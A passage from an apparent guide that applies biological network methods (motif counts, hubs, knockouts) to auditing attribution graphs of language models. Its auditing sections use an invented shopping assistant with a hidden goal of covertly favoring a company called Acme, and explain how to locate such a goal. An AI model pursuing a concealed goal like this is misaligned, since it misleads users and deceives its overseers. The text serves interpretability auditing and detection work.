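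The newest attempt to explain these numbers is Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*. They split the mutual information between X and Z into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I_path + I_int

The first part is the information the direct and indirect routes would carry if they didn't interact. The second, the interference, is positive if the routes reinforce each other and negative if they work against each other. With one set of plausible values for the reaction rates, the types with the strongest interference were the most common in *E. coli*. The total information did not match how common the types were.

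This is an interesting correlation but weak evidence of a cause. The same settings did not reproduce the pattern in yeast, and manual exploration found none that did. Nandi and colleagues then used a program to search for reaction rates that matched the abundances in each organism. They required the four coherent types to share the same rates, and likewise the four incoherent types, which limits how freely the model can fit the data. Still, a model tuned to match the abundances doesn't independently predict them.

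The signs of the links also fit poorly with the idea that evolution favored loops because they carry more information. If that were the reason, the incoherent type in which interference destroys the most information should be the rarest of the incoherent types, but it is the most common.

### Feed-forward loops in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" form what biologists call a coherent feed-forward loop. This is unsurprising, because edges in an attribution graph only run forward. Any three nodes that are all connected to one another therefore form a feed-forward loop, so counting the loops is the same as counting triangles.

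In an invented example, 50 features have a fixed order and each possible forward edge is present with probability 0.3, which gives about 368 edges. There are 19,600 ways to choose three features, and each trio has all three edges, forming a feed-forward loop, with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The graph will therefore have about 529 feed-forward loops by chance.

Now suppose the features belong to two separate groups of 25, perhaps because they are active on two words between which no attention head moves information. If the same number of edges all fall within the groups, they are spread over only 600 possible pairs instead of 1,225, so the probability of an edge rises to about 0.61. The expected number of loops is

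2 × 2,300 × 0.6125³ ≈ 1,057

where 2,300 is the number of trios in each group. The number of loops has doubled without anything having selected for loops. If a researcher compared this graph with random forward graphs that have the same number of edges but ignore the groups, those graphs would average 529 loops with a standard deviation of about 20. The z-score would be about 26. Random graphs that kept the groups separate would average 1,057 loops, and the z-score would be close to zero.

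The z-score also grows with the size of the graph. With 100 features in two groups of 50 and the same overall density, it would be about 75, even though the graph would still have only twice as many loops as the null model predicts. The ratio of observed to expected loops is therefore easier to compare between graphs of different sizes.

The transcoder can also create loops. If each of the seven "Copenhagen" features in the per-layer graph described earlier fed into all the later ones, they would form 35 feed-forward loops. A cross-layer transcoder that represented all seven with one feature would produce none of these loops for the same model and prompt.

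Pruning may add to the problem. Stivala and Lomi mention evidence that applying a cutoff to normally distributed data can by itself produce clusters of connected nodes. The nodes left after pruning an attribution graph may also be more densely connected than those removed.

### A claim about 99 graphs

A submission to an online forum applied the biologists' method to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia and reported that feed-forward loops were more common than expected in every graph, with an average z-score of 25.7. The forum rejected the submission as machine-written, but auditors may well encounter the claim elsewhere.

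According to the submission, the comparison used 1,000 rewired versions of each graph, which kept every node's number of incoming and outgoing edges and allowed no backward edges, but its results contradict this. It reported a strong shortage of patterns in which two nodes each have an edge to the other, with average z-scores between about −15 and −17 for the main types. An attribution graph can't contain such a pair, because one of the two edges would run backward. If the random graphs had no backward edges either, they would never contain such a pair, so the average and standard deviation of the count would both be zero and the z-score would be undefined (0/0). The reported scores are possible only if the random graphs contained backward edges.

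A second check leads to the same conclusion. For a prompt asking how to make a bomb, the submission reported an excess of both feed-forward loops (z = 19.0) and open chains, in which A feeds B and B feeds C but A doesn't feed C (z = 7.9). A node with three incoming and four outgoing edges has twelve two-step paths running through it. In a graph without backward edges, each of these paths is either an open chain or part of a feed-forward loop. Rewiring that follows the stated rules can't change the total number of paths, so each additional loop would leave one fewer open chain. The two z-scores would therefore have to be equal and opposite, but the reported scores are both positive.

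Comparing against random graphs that allow backward edges would explain both results. In the 50-feature example, placing the 368 edges at random in either direction gives about 397 feed-forward loops and 28 pairs of nodes with edges both ways. A random graph with only forward edges has 529 loops and no such pairs, so by comparison it would seem to have too many loops and too few two-way connections. The reported average of 25.7 therefore combines the effect of forward information flow, which was already known, with that of any other structure in the graphs. Separating the two would require a rerun with random graphs that have only forward edges.

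### A fairer null model

A better comparison would keep everything about the attribution graph that researchers already understand and randomize the rest. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Start with the full graph, before pruning, and sort the nodes into cells by type, layer and token position.
2. For each node, shuffle the weights of its incoming edges among the sources in each cell. If a "Texas" feature receives +4, +1 and −2 from three features in the same layer on the word "Dallas", those three numbers change places. The total input to "Texas" stays the same, no edge runs backward, and no new edge connects words between which no information moved.
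3. Prune each shuffled graph with the same thresholds as the real one, after calculating influence again.
4. Count the loops, and report what share of the shuffled graphs had at least as many as the real one, along with the ratio of observed to expected loops. Coherent and incoherent loops should have separate counts.
5. Test the procedure on some of the shuffled graphs as if they were real. About 5 percent of them should pass a 5 percent significance test, and none should contain a cycle or a pair of nodes with edges both ways.

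The order of the first three steps matters because pruning before shuffling would leave almost nothing to shuffle. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active on each token, so a cell (one layer at one token) contains about five, which can be arranged in 120 ways. A pruned graph with 55 nodes would have at most one node in most cells.

Birmelé's null model uses a similar idea for gene networks. It assigns each gene to a class, and the probability of an edge depends only on the classes of the two genes it joins. If the two groups in the 50-feature example were the classes, this model would correctly predict 1,057 loops.

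The shuffling described above doesn't preserve how many strong outgoing edges each feature has, so a few highly connected features could produce an apparent excess of loops. A second version of the test should keep these numbers roughly constant. If the excess then disappears, the highly connected features were producing it. It also helps to count how often the pattern occurs in sets of nodes that don't overlap, as Milo and colleagues did, so that one pair of features with 20 shared targets doesn't count as 20 separate cases.

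### What a surviving motif would leave open

If an excess of loops remained after these controls, it would show that trios of features are more connected than their layers, positions and edge weights suggest. The transcoder might still be causing the excess, so the next step would be to repeat the count with a different transcoder or a graph of neurons.

The excess would not show that language models filter out brief signals as *E. coli* does. That filtering depends on the time a protein takes to build up. An attribution graph describes one pass through the model, in which each feature has a single activation at each position, so the graph has no equivalent of a brief signal.

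A loop could still make a feature require two inputs. Suppose feature C receives +2 from A and +2 from B. C needs both inputs if its threshold is 3, but either one is enough if its threshold is 1. The wiring is the same in both cases, as it was in Ingram and colleagues' models. Biologists often have to guess a circuit's logic because they lack these numbers, but interpretability researchers can look up the threshold and the exact inputs, so they have little reason to guess the logic from the shape of the graph.

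How often a pattern occurs is also a poor guide to whether it matters on a given prompt. A model might check for a dangerous request in only one place, and counting motifs would not reveal that check's importance. To find out whether the model worked out the state first, an auditor learns more by measuring how much of the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" runs through "Texas" than by counting the graph's feed-forward loops.

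## Judging claims that a few nodes are in charge

If one gene or feature controlled the rest, the thousands of other nodes would be less important to understand, so the claim is tempting. Biologists call a node with unusually many connections a hub. Early studies suggested that hubs follow from a general law of networks and that cells depend on them more than on other nodes. Later work weakened the evidence for this law and found that some hubs had many recorded connections mainly because researchers had tested them so often.

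Similarly, a feature can be ranked among the most influential in an attribution graph for several reasons that have nothing to do with goals. If an auditor finds a suspicious feature there, its high rank alone doesn't show that it is the model's goal.

### The scale-free claim

In 1999, the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that three very different networks had the same distribution of connections. As Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recounts, the share of nodes with k connections fell off as a power law:

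P(k) ∝ k^(−α)

If α is 2.5, nodes with 100 connections are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 10, which are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 1. The ratio is the same at every scale, so researchers call these networks scale-free. In a random network where nodes average 3 connections, a node with 30 would practically never occur, but a scale-free network of any size contains some. Barabási and Albert proposed that such networks grow by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections.

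Biologists soon reported the same pattern in cells, though in gene networks it seems to apply in only one direction. Mason and Verwoerd (2008), in *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, note that the distribution of the number of genes a regulator controls appears to follow a power law, while the distribution of the number of regulators per gene falls off much faster. Hardly any gene has very many regulators, even though a few transcription factors have very many targets.

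The best-known evidence that hubs matter comes from *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (Jeong, Mason and colleagues, 2001), which studied 1,870 yeast proteins joined by 2,240 edges. Each edge means that two proteins physically bind. About 62 percent of the proteins with more than 15 connections were essential, meaning that yeast died without them, compared with about 21 percent of those with five or fewer.

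Hubs were three times as likely to be essential to the cell's survival as proteins with five or fewer connections. But hubs were only about 0.7 percent of the proteins with known effects, or a dozen at most, while proteins with five or fewer connections made up 93 percent. On these figures, essential proteins with few connections outnumbered essential hubs by about 45 to 1, so someone who studied only the hubs would have missed nearly all the essential proteins.

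### Patterns created by partial data

In 2005, biologists had tested between 10 and 80 percent of the proteins in each organism they studied, so every network was a sample of a larger one. Stumpf, Wiuf and May (2005), in *Subnets of scale-free networks are not scale-free*, worked out what sampling does. If each protein enters the sample with probability p, a sampled protein with i connections keeps k of them with probability

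C(i, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(i−k)

where C(i, k) again counts combinations. On average the protein keeps a share p of its connections. *The effects of incomplete protein interaction data on structural and evolutionary inferences* gives an example from yeast, where the largest hub has 283 connections in the full dataset but would have about 57 in a 20 percent sample. Stumpf and colleagues proved that a sample from a scale-free network is not strictly scale-free, because it contains too many nodes with few connections. Only the far end of the distribution keeps its shape.

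Sampling can also make a network look scale-free when it isn't, as Bertin, Han and colleagues (2005) argued for random networks in *Effect of sampling on topology predictions of protein-protein interaction networks*. Most nodes in a random network have close to the average number of connections, so the distribution of connections peaks near the average. *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* explains that this peak disappears when the sample's average falls below 2, leaving a steady decline that resembles a power law. It also notes that most measured networks have a higher average, so sampling a random network can't fully explain why they look scale-free. The 2001 yeast network averaged about 2.4, not far above 2.

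*Topological and statistical analyses of gene regulatory networks* reports that gene networks stay scale-free when researchers sample edges instead of nodes. But sampling edges reduces a node's connections by the same formula as sampling nodes, so the disagreement with Stumpf and colleagues is probably about how closely a network must follow a power law to count as scale-free.

That question also divides researchers who study complete datasets. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 datasets from biology, technology and other fields. Only 4 percent met their strictest definition of a scale-free network, and 49 percent showed not even indirect evidence of a power law. In 88 percent, a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted at least as well as a power law. In their 2018 preprint, 61 percent of the biological datasets showed no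 evidence of a power law, though many of these were maps of how fungi grow. *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks* later found that a power law was plausible for only 6 percent of the biochemical networks it tested.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that nobody should expect a perfect power law in messy data. They allowed the formula an extra factor that changes slowly as k grows, such as a logarithm. Under this looser definition, 49 percent of the undirected networks they tested counted as power-law networks. But they also had to set an upper limit on the exponent, and they call their choice of 5 completely arbitrary. Holme adds that some researchers apply the term "scale-free" only to what a network would become if it grew forever, a claim that no finite dataset can refute.

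Someone trying to understand one particular network has little need to settle whether the number of connections per node follows a power law or a log-normal distribution. All sides accept that some nodes have far more connections than others, and neither distribution would show whether those nodes are in control.

### Hubs that researchers made

A more serious problem is that the number of recorded connections depends on how often researchers looked for them. In many experiments, they use one protein as bait and record which others stick to it. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* distinguishes technical bias, which comes from the equipment, from study bias, which comes from researchers' choice of bait. *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies* found that commonly studied proteins were more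 likely to be studied again soon.

In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* (2024), Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues simulated tests on 16,777 proteins in a cell where no proteins bind. They gave each test a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false positive and used each protein as bait as often as researchers had in reality. The resulting network passed the usual test for a power law, although every edge was false.

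Each time a protein serves as bait, it picks up about 16,777 / 1,700, or 10, false partners. A protein that serves 100 times therefore gets about 960, allowing for repeats. The real distribution of bait use is close to a power law, so the distribution of false partners is too.

Blumenthal and colleagues then looked for the real hubs in a human network compiled from 41,862 studies. The 50 proteins with the most connections were strongly associated with cancer. This association disappeared when they divided each protein's connections by the number of times it had served as bait, and it was also absent from a single large survey designed to avoid study bias. When they counted only the times a protein bound to another protein used as bait, the top 50 included many chaperones, which help other proteins fold and so plausibly do bind to many of them.

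The three corrections gave different lists, and Blumenthal and colleagues say they can't prove that any of them removes all the bias. The simulation also doesn't show that real cells lack hubs. Study bias is a weaker objection to the 2001 result on essential proteins, because most of its data came from systematic screens.

Sorting hubs into types has been just as contentious. One proposal divided them into "party" hubs, whose activity rises and falls with that of their partners, and "date" hubs, whose activity doesn't, presumably because they meet different partners at different times. It was based on evidence that hubs seemed to form two separate groups when ranked by this correlation. Other researchers disputed that evidence, and Blumenthal and colleagues suggest checking whether the proportions of the two types change after correcting for bait use. If hubs lie along a continuous range,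 the two types exist only because someone chose a cutoff.

### Judging a regulator by its targets

Researchers use master-regulator analysis to identify which transcription factors best explain a particular change, such as the difference between tumor cells and healthy ones. This is a narrower question than whether a gene is a hub. They first infer each factor's targets, often with ARACNE, and note whether the factor activates or represses each one. Then they measure which genes are expressed differently in the two kinds of cell. A factor scores well if expression is mostly up in the genes it activates and mostly down in the genes it represses.

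Suppose 500 of 10,000 genes are more active in the tumor. Factor A activates 1,000 genes, including 60 of the 500. Factor B activates only 40 genes, including 15 of the 500. By chance, we would expect 50 of A's targets and 2 of B's to be among the 500. B is therefore the far better candidate for explaining the change, even though A is the bigger hub and has four times as many targets among the 500.

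The analysis doesn't require the factor's own mRNA to change. This is useful because a cell can switch a protein on or off after making it, and measuring mRNA wouldn't detect that.

A high score still doesn't prove control. If factor C shares most of B's targets, it will score well even if it does nothing in the tumor. Researchers can remove the shared targets and see which factor still scores well on the rest. The target lists are also inferred, so they contain errors. A true master regulator may also have a backup, as *elt-2* did in the worm's gut, so the final test is an experiment.

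### Why a feature can rank high

You can learn little from counting edges in an attribution graph, because almost every pair of features has some small weight between them. Researchers rank nodes by influence instead, but a feature can have high influence without explaining why the model gave one answer rather than another.

One reason is that a node may be active nearly all the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) studies sparse autoencoder features that are active on a large share of tokens. Some track position in the text, some mark parts of speech, and some regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. When the researchers removed the part of the model's activity that these features describe and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, far fewer dense features appeared, which suggests that they reflect something in the model rather than a quirk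 of training. A dense feature can be real, useful and highly influential and still have nothing to do with the behavior under investigation.

A feature can also be necessary for the type of answer without determining the answer itself. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for "sport" promoted basketball, football and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan promoted basketball and reduced the score for football. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer, but only the Jordan features distinguished basketball from football.

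Feature splitting distorts the ranking in the other direction. If ten narrow features share one concept, each may have an influence of 0.03 and rank below a single dense feature at 0.10. The ten sum to 0.30, but that is correct only if no path runs through more than one of them. If one feature feeds only a second, and the second has no other input, both have the same influence, and adding them counts it twice. The right figure for a group is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through at least one member.

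Finally, the transcoder may have failed to learn a feature as influential as the top one. Suppose the top feature has an influence of 0.25 in a graph with a replacement score of 0.61. The other 39 percent of backward walks end at error nodes, so a missing feature could have more influence than the top feature. The 0.39 is only a rough upper limit on its influence, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel out within one error node.

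### Measuring specificity as well as influence

Biologists compare tumor cells with healthy ones, and an auditor needs a similar comparison. Consider an invented shopping assistant that may have learned to favor a company called Acme. The auditor collects 50 prompts on which it recommends an Acme product even though a competitor's is better. The matched prompts are 50 similar requests for which Acme's product really is the best, so the model gives the same answer for a good reason. The average results might look like this, counting an inactive feature's influence as zero:

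| Feature | Ordinary prompts where active | Influence, biased answers | Influence, justified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Acme" | 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Position in sentence | 95% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product comparisons | 3% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Acme's profits | 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

(The influences can add up to more than 1 because one path can pass through several features.)

"Acme's profits" ranks last by influence but first by the difference between the two sets of prompts, with a difference of 0.11. Correcting for how often each feature is active would have exposed the position feature, but not "say Acme", which is rarely active and produces the answer. Only the matched prompts show that "say Acme" has the same effect whether or not the answer is biased.

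The auditor should rank features by this difference and not by the ratio, which can be huge for a feature with almost no influence.

Activity rates can also mislead, because feature databases often give the share of tokens on which a feature is active, whereas an auditor may count prompts. A feature active on 2 percent of tokens would be active at least once in about 87 percent of 100-token prompts if its activity were spread at random, so finding it in 45 of 50 suspicious prompts would mean very little. The auditor should compare rates at the same position in each prompt, or count whole prompts in both the suspicious set and the comparison set.

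Ameisen and colleagues suggest a related shortcut: ignoring features that are active on every prompt in a family. This would make graphs easier to read, but it is risky in an audit for hidden goals. If the assistant always tries to increase Acme's profits, the relevant feature could be active on every prompt, including the justified ones. The shortcut would remove that feature, and its difference in the table's comparison would be near zero. The auditor should therefore list dense features separately instead of discarding them. To check them, the auditor could use requests in which Acme has nothing to gain, or compare the model with a version from before the training that might have created the goal.

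### What would make a feature the seat of a goal

The logic of master-regulator analysis also works here, with one important change. Biologists study a factor's targets partly because they can't easily measure the factor's own activity, but an auditor can read a feature's activity directly and calculate how much of each target's change the feature caused.

Suppose a "praise" feature has an average pre-activation of 2.0 on the justified answers and 5.0 on the biased ones, and the edge to it from the candidate, "Acme's profits", grows from 0.1 to 2.5. The candidate then accounts for 2.4 of the 3.0 increase, or 80 percent. Suppose also that a "competitor's strengths" feature falls from 4.0 to 1.0, but the candidate's edge to it changes only from −0.1 to −0.4, which is 10 percent of the drop. Something else is suppressing "competitor's strengths", so "Acme's profits" can't be the only feature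 behind the bias. If we had checked only whether the targets moved in the expected direction, we would have counted both as successes.

Showing that a goal is located in one feature would take much more than a high rank and a suggestive label. The feature should be active across many products and wordings when the model favors Acme without good reason. It should also drive different behaviors that the goal would explain, such as praising Acme, leaving out a competitor's strengths and steering unrelated conversations toward shopping. A feature that only makes the model say "Acme" could reflect a habit instead. The feature should account for most of the change in each case, and the error nodes should be too small to hide an equally strong cause. The same result should appear with another transcoder or in a graph of neurons. Switching the feature off in the original model should stop all these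 behaviors but leave ordinary recommendations intact.

Few features are likely to pass all these tests, partly because a model can spread a goal over many features or have a backup. If "Acme's profits" passes only some of the tests, the auditor can still usefully report that it is active mainly on biased recommendations and accounts for 80 percent of the increase in praise. This finding doesn't imply that removing the feature would remove the bias.

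## Testing the graph by switching parts off

A feature can account for most of a change in an attribution graph and still be dispensable, because something else may take over when it is gone. Researchers can test this by switching the feature off in the original model, much as biologists disable a gene. Biologists have done this for most of the transcription factors in yeast, and found that most of the genes near a factor's binding sites did not respond when that factor was missing.

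Biologists spent years working out why. One reason is that cells have backups, and language models have something similar. Another is that a knockout can seem to confirm an edge by coincidence, and the same can happen when a feature is switched off.

### What a missing response can mean

If gene C changes when researchers disable gene A, and stays the same in otherwise identical untreated cells, then A affects C, either directly or through other genes. If C doesn't change, the result is much harder to interpret. A may have no effect on C, another gene may do the same job, or A may matter only under conditions that the experiment left out. For example, deleting *lacI* from *E. coli* that is already growing on lactose changes little, because the lactose has already disabled the repressor that *lacI* encodes.

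Sometimes researchers can't confirm that a knockout worked. Brent excluded 32 yeast transcription factors in *Dual threshold optimization and network inference reveal convergent evidence* because their measured activity in the deletion strain was still more than half its normal level. A deleted gene makes no mRNA, so these readings were probably background noise from genes that are normally barely active.

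### Binding without a response

Hu, Killion and Iyer (2007) deleted more than 260 yeast transcription factors, one per strain, and measured which genes changed expression. Other researchers had already mapped where most of these factors bind to DNA. In *Backup in gene regulatory networks explains differences between binding and knockout results*, Gitter, Siegfried and colleagues (2009) report that the two datasets matched poorly. Only 3 percent of the genes with a factor bound nearby responded to its deletion, and only 3 percent of the genes that responded had the factor bound nearby.

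This was surprising because many methods for building gene networks assumed that a transcription factor usually regulates the genes it binds. *Functional redundancy of transcription factors* mentions three computational studies that had estimated that about 60 percent of binding targets are functional.

Gitter and colleagues first checked whether the cutoffs caused the disagreement. They tried a wide range of significance thresholds for both datasets, and the disagreement remained. They then dropped genes that respond to many different knockouts, since these probably react to the general stress of losing a gene, and kept only binding sites conserved in related species. This helped a little, and the share of bound genes that responded rose to 6.7 percent.

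Newer knockout data matched better, but still poorly. For a typical factor in Brent's comparison, 18 percent of the genes it bound responded when it was deleted. For 25 of the 97 factors, none did. Deleting a factor typically changed the expression of 318 genes, so the factors were active under the test conditions, but most of those genes weren't ones the factor bound.

Even a gene that is both bound and responsive may not be a real target. Deleting the factor Gln3 changed the expression of 43 percent of all yeast genes, and 53 percent of the genes that Gln3 binds near. Suppose Gln3 binds near 100 genes. If every real target responds, and the other bound genes respond at the general rate of 43 percent, then only about 18 of the 100 are real targets. Another 35 respond by coincidence. A biologist who accepted all 53 responsive genes as confirmed targets would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

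### Backup genes

Genes sometimes duplicate during evolution, and the two copies, called paralogs, may continue to do similar work. Gitter and colleagues suspected that many transcription factors have a paralog that can fill in for them. They sorted the factors by how closely their nearest paralog resembled them. None of the genes bound by factors with a very close paralog responded to the knockout, compared with more than 12 percent of those bound by factors without one. The bound genes also matched the genes that responded less well when a factor and its paralog interact with many of the same proteins.

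A double knockout tests this idea because it removes the backup too. Deleting the yeast factor Pdr1 affected 1 percent of the genes it binds near, but deleting it together with its paralog Pdr3 affected 19 percent. In another pair, the figure rose from 0 to 8 percent for Yhp1 and from 1 to 9 percent for Yox1. These three overlaps were much larger than chance would explain, although deleting two factors may well change more genes overall, which would raise the percentages by chance. Pdr3's own figure rose from 0 to 4 percent, which was not statistically significant.

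Backups can work in at least two ways. The factors Met31 and Met32 share more than 60 percent of their targets, so each is already in place when the other disappears. Fkh1 and Fkh2 share fewer targets, but Fkh1 binds more strongly to Fkh2's targets when Fkh2 is missing. This kind of response to a loss is usually called compensation. It makes knockouts harder to interpret, because the experiment then measures a cell that has adjusted to the loss.

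Redundancy explains only part of the gap between binding and response. Even among factors without a close paralog, most of the bound genes did not respond. The full title of *Functional redundancy of transcription factors* presents redundancy as the reason most binding targets are unaffected, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

Gitter and colleagues also tried to explain the opposite mismatch, in which genes respond to a factor's knockout although the factor doesn't bind near them. When they allowed a path of up to two steps through known protein interactions and binding sites, they could account for 22 percent of the knockout effects. Longer paths accounted for more, but the match became less statistically significant, a sign of overfitting. In a dense network, a long enough path leads from almost any node to any other. The same is true of an attribution graph, so the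 existence of a path from a feature to an observed effect is poor evidence that the path carried the effect.

### Faster experiments and larger ones

A deletion strain has many generations to adapt, and indirect effects have time to spread. One remedy is to measure sooner. *Mapping functional transcription factor networks from gene expression data* relies on the observation that disturbing a transcription factor affects its direct targets most, and that the effect fades quickly as it passes through the network.

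Brent used data from an experiment that switched factors on instead of deleting them and measured the cells repeatedly over 90 minutes. Fifteen minutes after the cells began making Gln3, 60 percent of the bound genes had responded, compared with only 24 percent of all genes. By the same rough calculation as before, about 47 of every 100 bound genes would be real targets and another 13 would have responded by coincidence.

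*Low overlap of transcription factor DNA binding and regulatory targets* (2025), the most thorough attempt so far, combined binding and expression data for nearly all of yeast's transcription factors and still found a large mismatch between the genes each factor binds near and the genes it regulates. As Fred Hutch's *Rethinking gene regulation* (2025) explains, the researchers made cells rapidly destroy 126 factors, one at a time, and measured only newly made RNA, which left the cells little time to compensate. Many genes responded even though the researchers could detect no binding nearby, so slow adaptation can't fully explain the mismatch. Nobody yet knows how factors regulate these distant genes.

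Single-cell screens, like those behind CausalBench, have extended knockouts to more genes. Each cell receives a short guide RNA that directs a protein to block one gene. Sequencing then shows which guide the cell received and how active its other genes are. Testing genes in pairs is still a problem because there are so many pairs. Yeast has about 150 transcription factors, which form 11,175 pairs, while the 1,600 or so human factors form almost 1.3 million.

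Guides sometimes block the wrong gene, so researchers normally use several different guides for each target and include guides that match no gene at all. If only one of three guides produces an effect, that guide probably hit something else. Drugs can also hit the wrong target. Hill and colleagues tested a predicted link from the protein Chk2 to another protein in breast cancer cells, using an inhibitor that blocks Chk1 as strongly as Chk2. The predicted change occurred, but blocking Chk1 could have caused it.

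Hill and colleagues avoided a more common mistake, testing only where the theory predicts an effect. They tested five new edges both in cells where their network contained the edge and in cells where it didn't. They found some support for all five, but also some effects where the network predicted none. They also used a different laboratory technique to repeat 134 of their original observations, including cases where nothing had changed, and 104 (78 percent) held up. But only 3 of the 13 differences between growth conditions did.

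### How to switch off a feature

Switching off a feature is more complicated than deleting a gene, because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers. Subtracting the feature's contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 2 to the output at layer 3. In the original model, the 2 may be layer 3's response to the 4. Subtracting 4 at layer 2 then already lowers layer 3's output by 2, and subtracting another 2 at layer 3 lowers it by 4 in total, twice as much as it should.

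Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers and calculate what every MLP output in that range should be without the feature. Then they hold the outputs at those values and let the model run normally after that range. In the example, layer 3's output falls by exactly 2.

The drawback is that nothing inside the range can respond to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, the change may weaken another feature at layer 3, but the fixed values at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least some of the effects of that. If the range covered the whole model, there would be nothing left to test.

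*Iterative patching* lets features inside the range respond. It uses the transcoder to recalculate them layer by layer, then puts the resulting activity back into the model at the end of the range. But each recalculation adds some transcoder error. The responses within the range also come from the transcoder rather than the original model, so this is a weaker check on whether the transcoder and the model work in the same way. In both methods, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed.

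### Predictions that can hardly fail

An experiment on the original model is hardly an independent test of the graph's direct edges. In the earlier invented example, "Dallas" supplied 4.0 of the 4.5 units of input to "Texas". Removing "Dallas" will reduce that input to 0.5, because the experiment subtracts the same vector that the researchers used to calculate the edge and measures the result with the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges when attention is frozen. Confirmation is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input.

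Weakening "Texas" mainly tests whether the original model's MLPs respond by pushing less toward "Austin", as the transcoder implies they would. They might not, because the transcoder learned only to imitate their outputs on ordinary text.

A list of successes should therefore count predictions about direct edges separately from the rest. If a paper confirms 9 of 10 predictions, including all 7 about direct edges, the graph has passed only 2 of 3 real tests.

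### What the published tests found

Ameisen and colleagues' test of feature pairs on 20 prompts, described earlier, gave a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and measured effect. This correlation compares only rankings, so it would be the same if every effect were ten times larger than the graph implied. Some of the pairs were connected by direct edges, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. A separate figure for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative. The patches covered three layers, starting with the feature's own layer, a choice Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary.

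Their second test is the one that gave a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the responses of the local replacement model and the original, one layer after the same disturbance. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, which fits the cosine. If the predicted change has the right size but points in a slightly different direction, the error is

‖predicted − actual‖² / ‖actual‖² = 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

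A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The prediction is clearly better than nothing, but a good part of the response is in a direction the graph doesn't show.

Over further layers, predictions of a change's direction gradually become less accurate, while errors in its predicted size can become enormous, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the normalization factors fixed, whereas the original model adjusts them. An auditor can put some trust in a prediction that a feature several layers away will weaken, but very little in a prediction of how much.

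The source of the disturbance also matters, because adding random directions to the model's activity produces states that rarely or never occur on real text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic test. Separate transcoders for each layer gave broadly similar cosines, with a smaller error one layer after the disturbance. In the largest versions, their errors then grew slightly faster across later layers.

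### Choices that favor a positive result

These averages look worse than the case studies, in which the interventions usually worked. One reason is that the case studies tested coarser claims. They also involved choices that make success more likely, most of which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

Setting a feature to zero often did not change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the graph for the acronym "NDAG", setting the "say _A" group to −1 times its normal activity had only a minor effect, but −5 times had a visible one. They suspect that their features capture each mechanism only partly, so removing the features leaves some of the mechanism running. That is plausible, but an experiment that pushes features below zero no longer resembles a gene knockout.

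Suppose a feature has an activity of 4 and adds 2 to the score of "Austin", which leads the second-highest answer by 3. Setting the feature to zero reduces the lead to 1, so "Austin" still wins. Setting it to −4 instead lowers the original score by 4, and "Austin" loses. The second result shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not that its normal contribution decided it. At −20, the score falls by 12, and even a feature with a minor role might change the answer.

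For each group, the researchers tried ending the patched range at different layers and generally used the layer with the largest effect. Taking the largest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the result. If a feature had no effect and 15 independent measurements varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 1.7. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the real bias is probably smaller.

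A better rule is to use the graph to predict how the effect changes with the range of layers. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so their effect should level off as the range approaches layer 13 and shrink once the range covers those later features and stops them from reacting. This predicted curve is harder to match by chance than a single maximum.

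If suppressing six features at once changes the answer, that does not show that all six matter, since one could have caused the whole change. Groups also differ in size. The "Say _A" group contained one feature and the "say D_" group contained six, so the same multiplier produces interventions of very different strength.

An explanation devised after an experiment can fit that result and still fail on the next one. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Without this second experiment, the first would have looked like striking confirmation. Ameisen and colleagues mention the mismatch and advise caution.

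### Models that repair themselves

Language models can also make up for a missing part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name.

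McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer often causes a later one to compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024) later found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, though it was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

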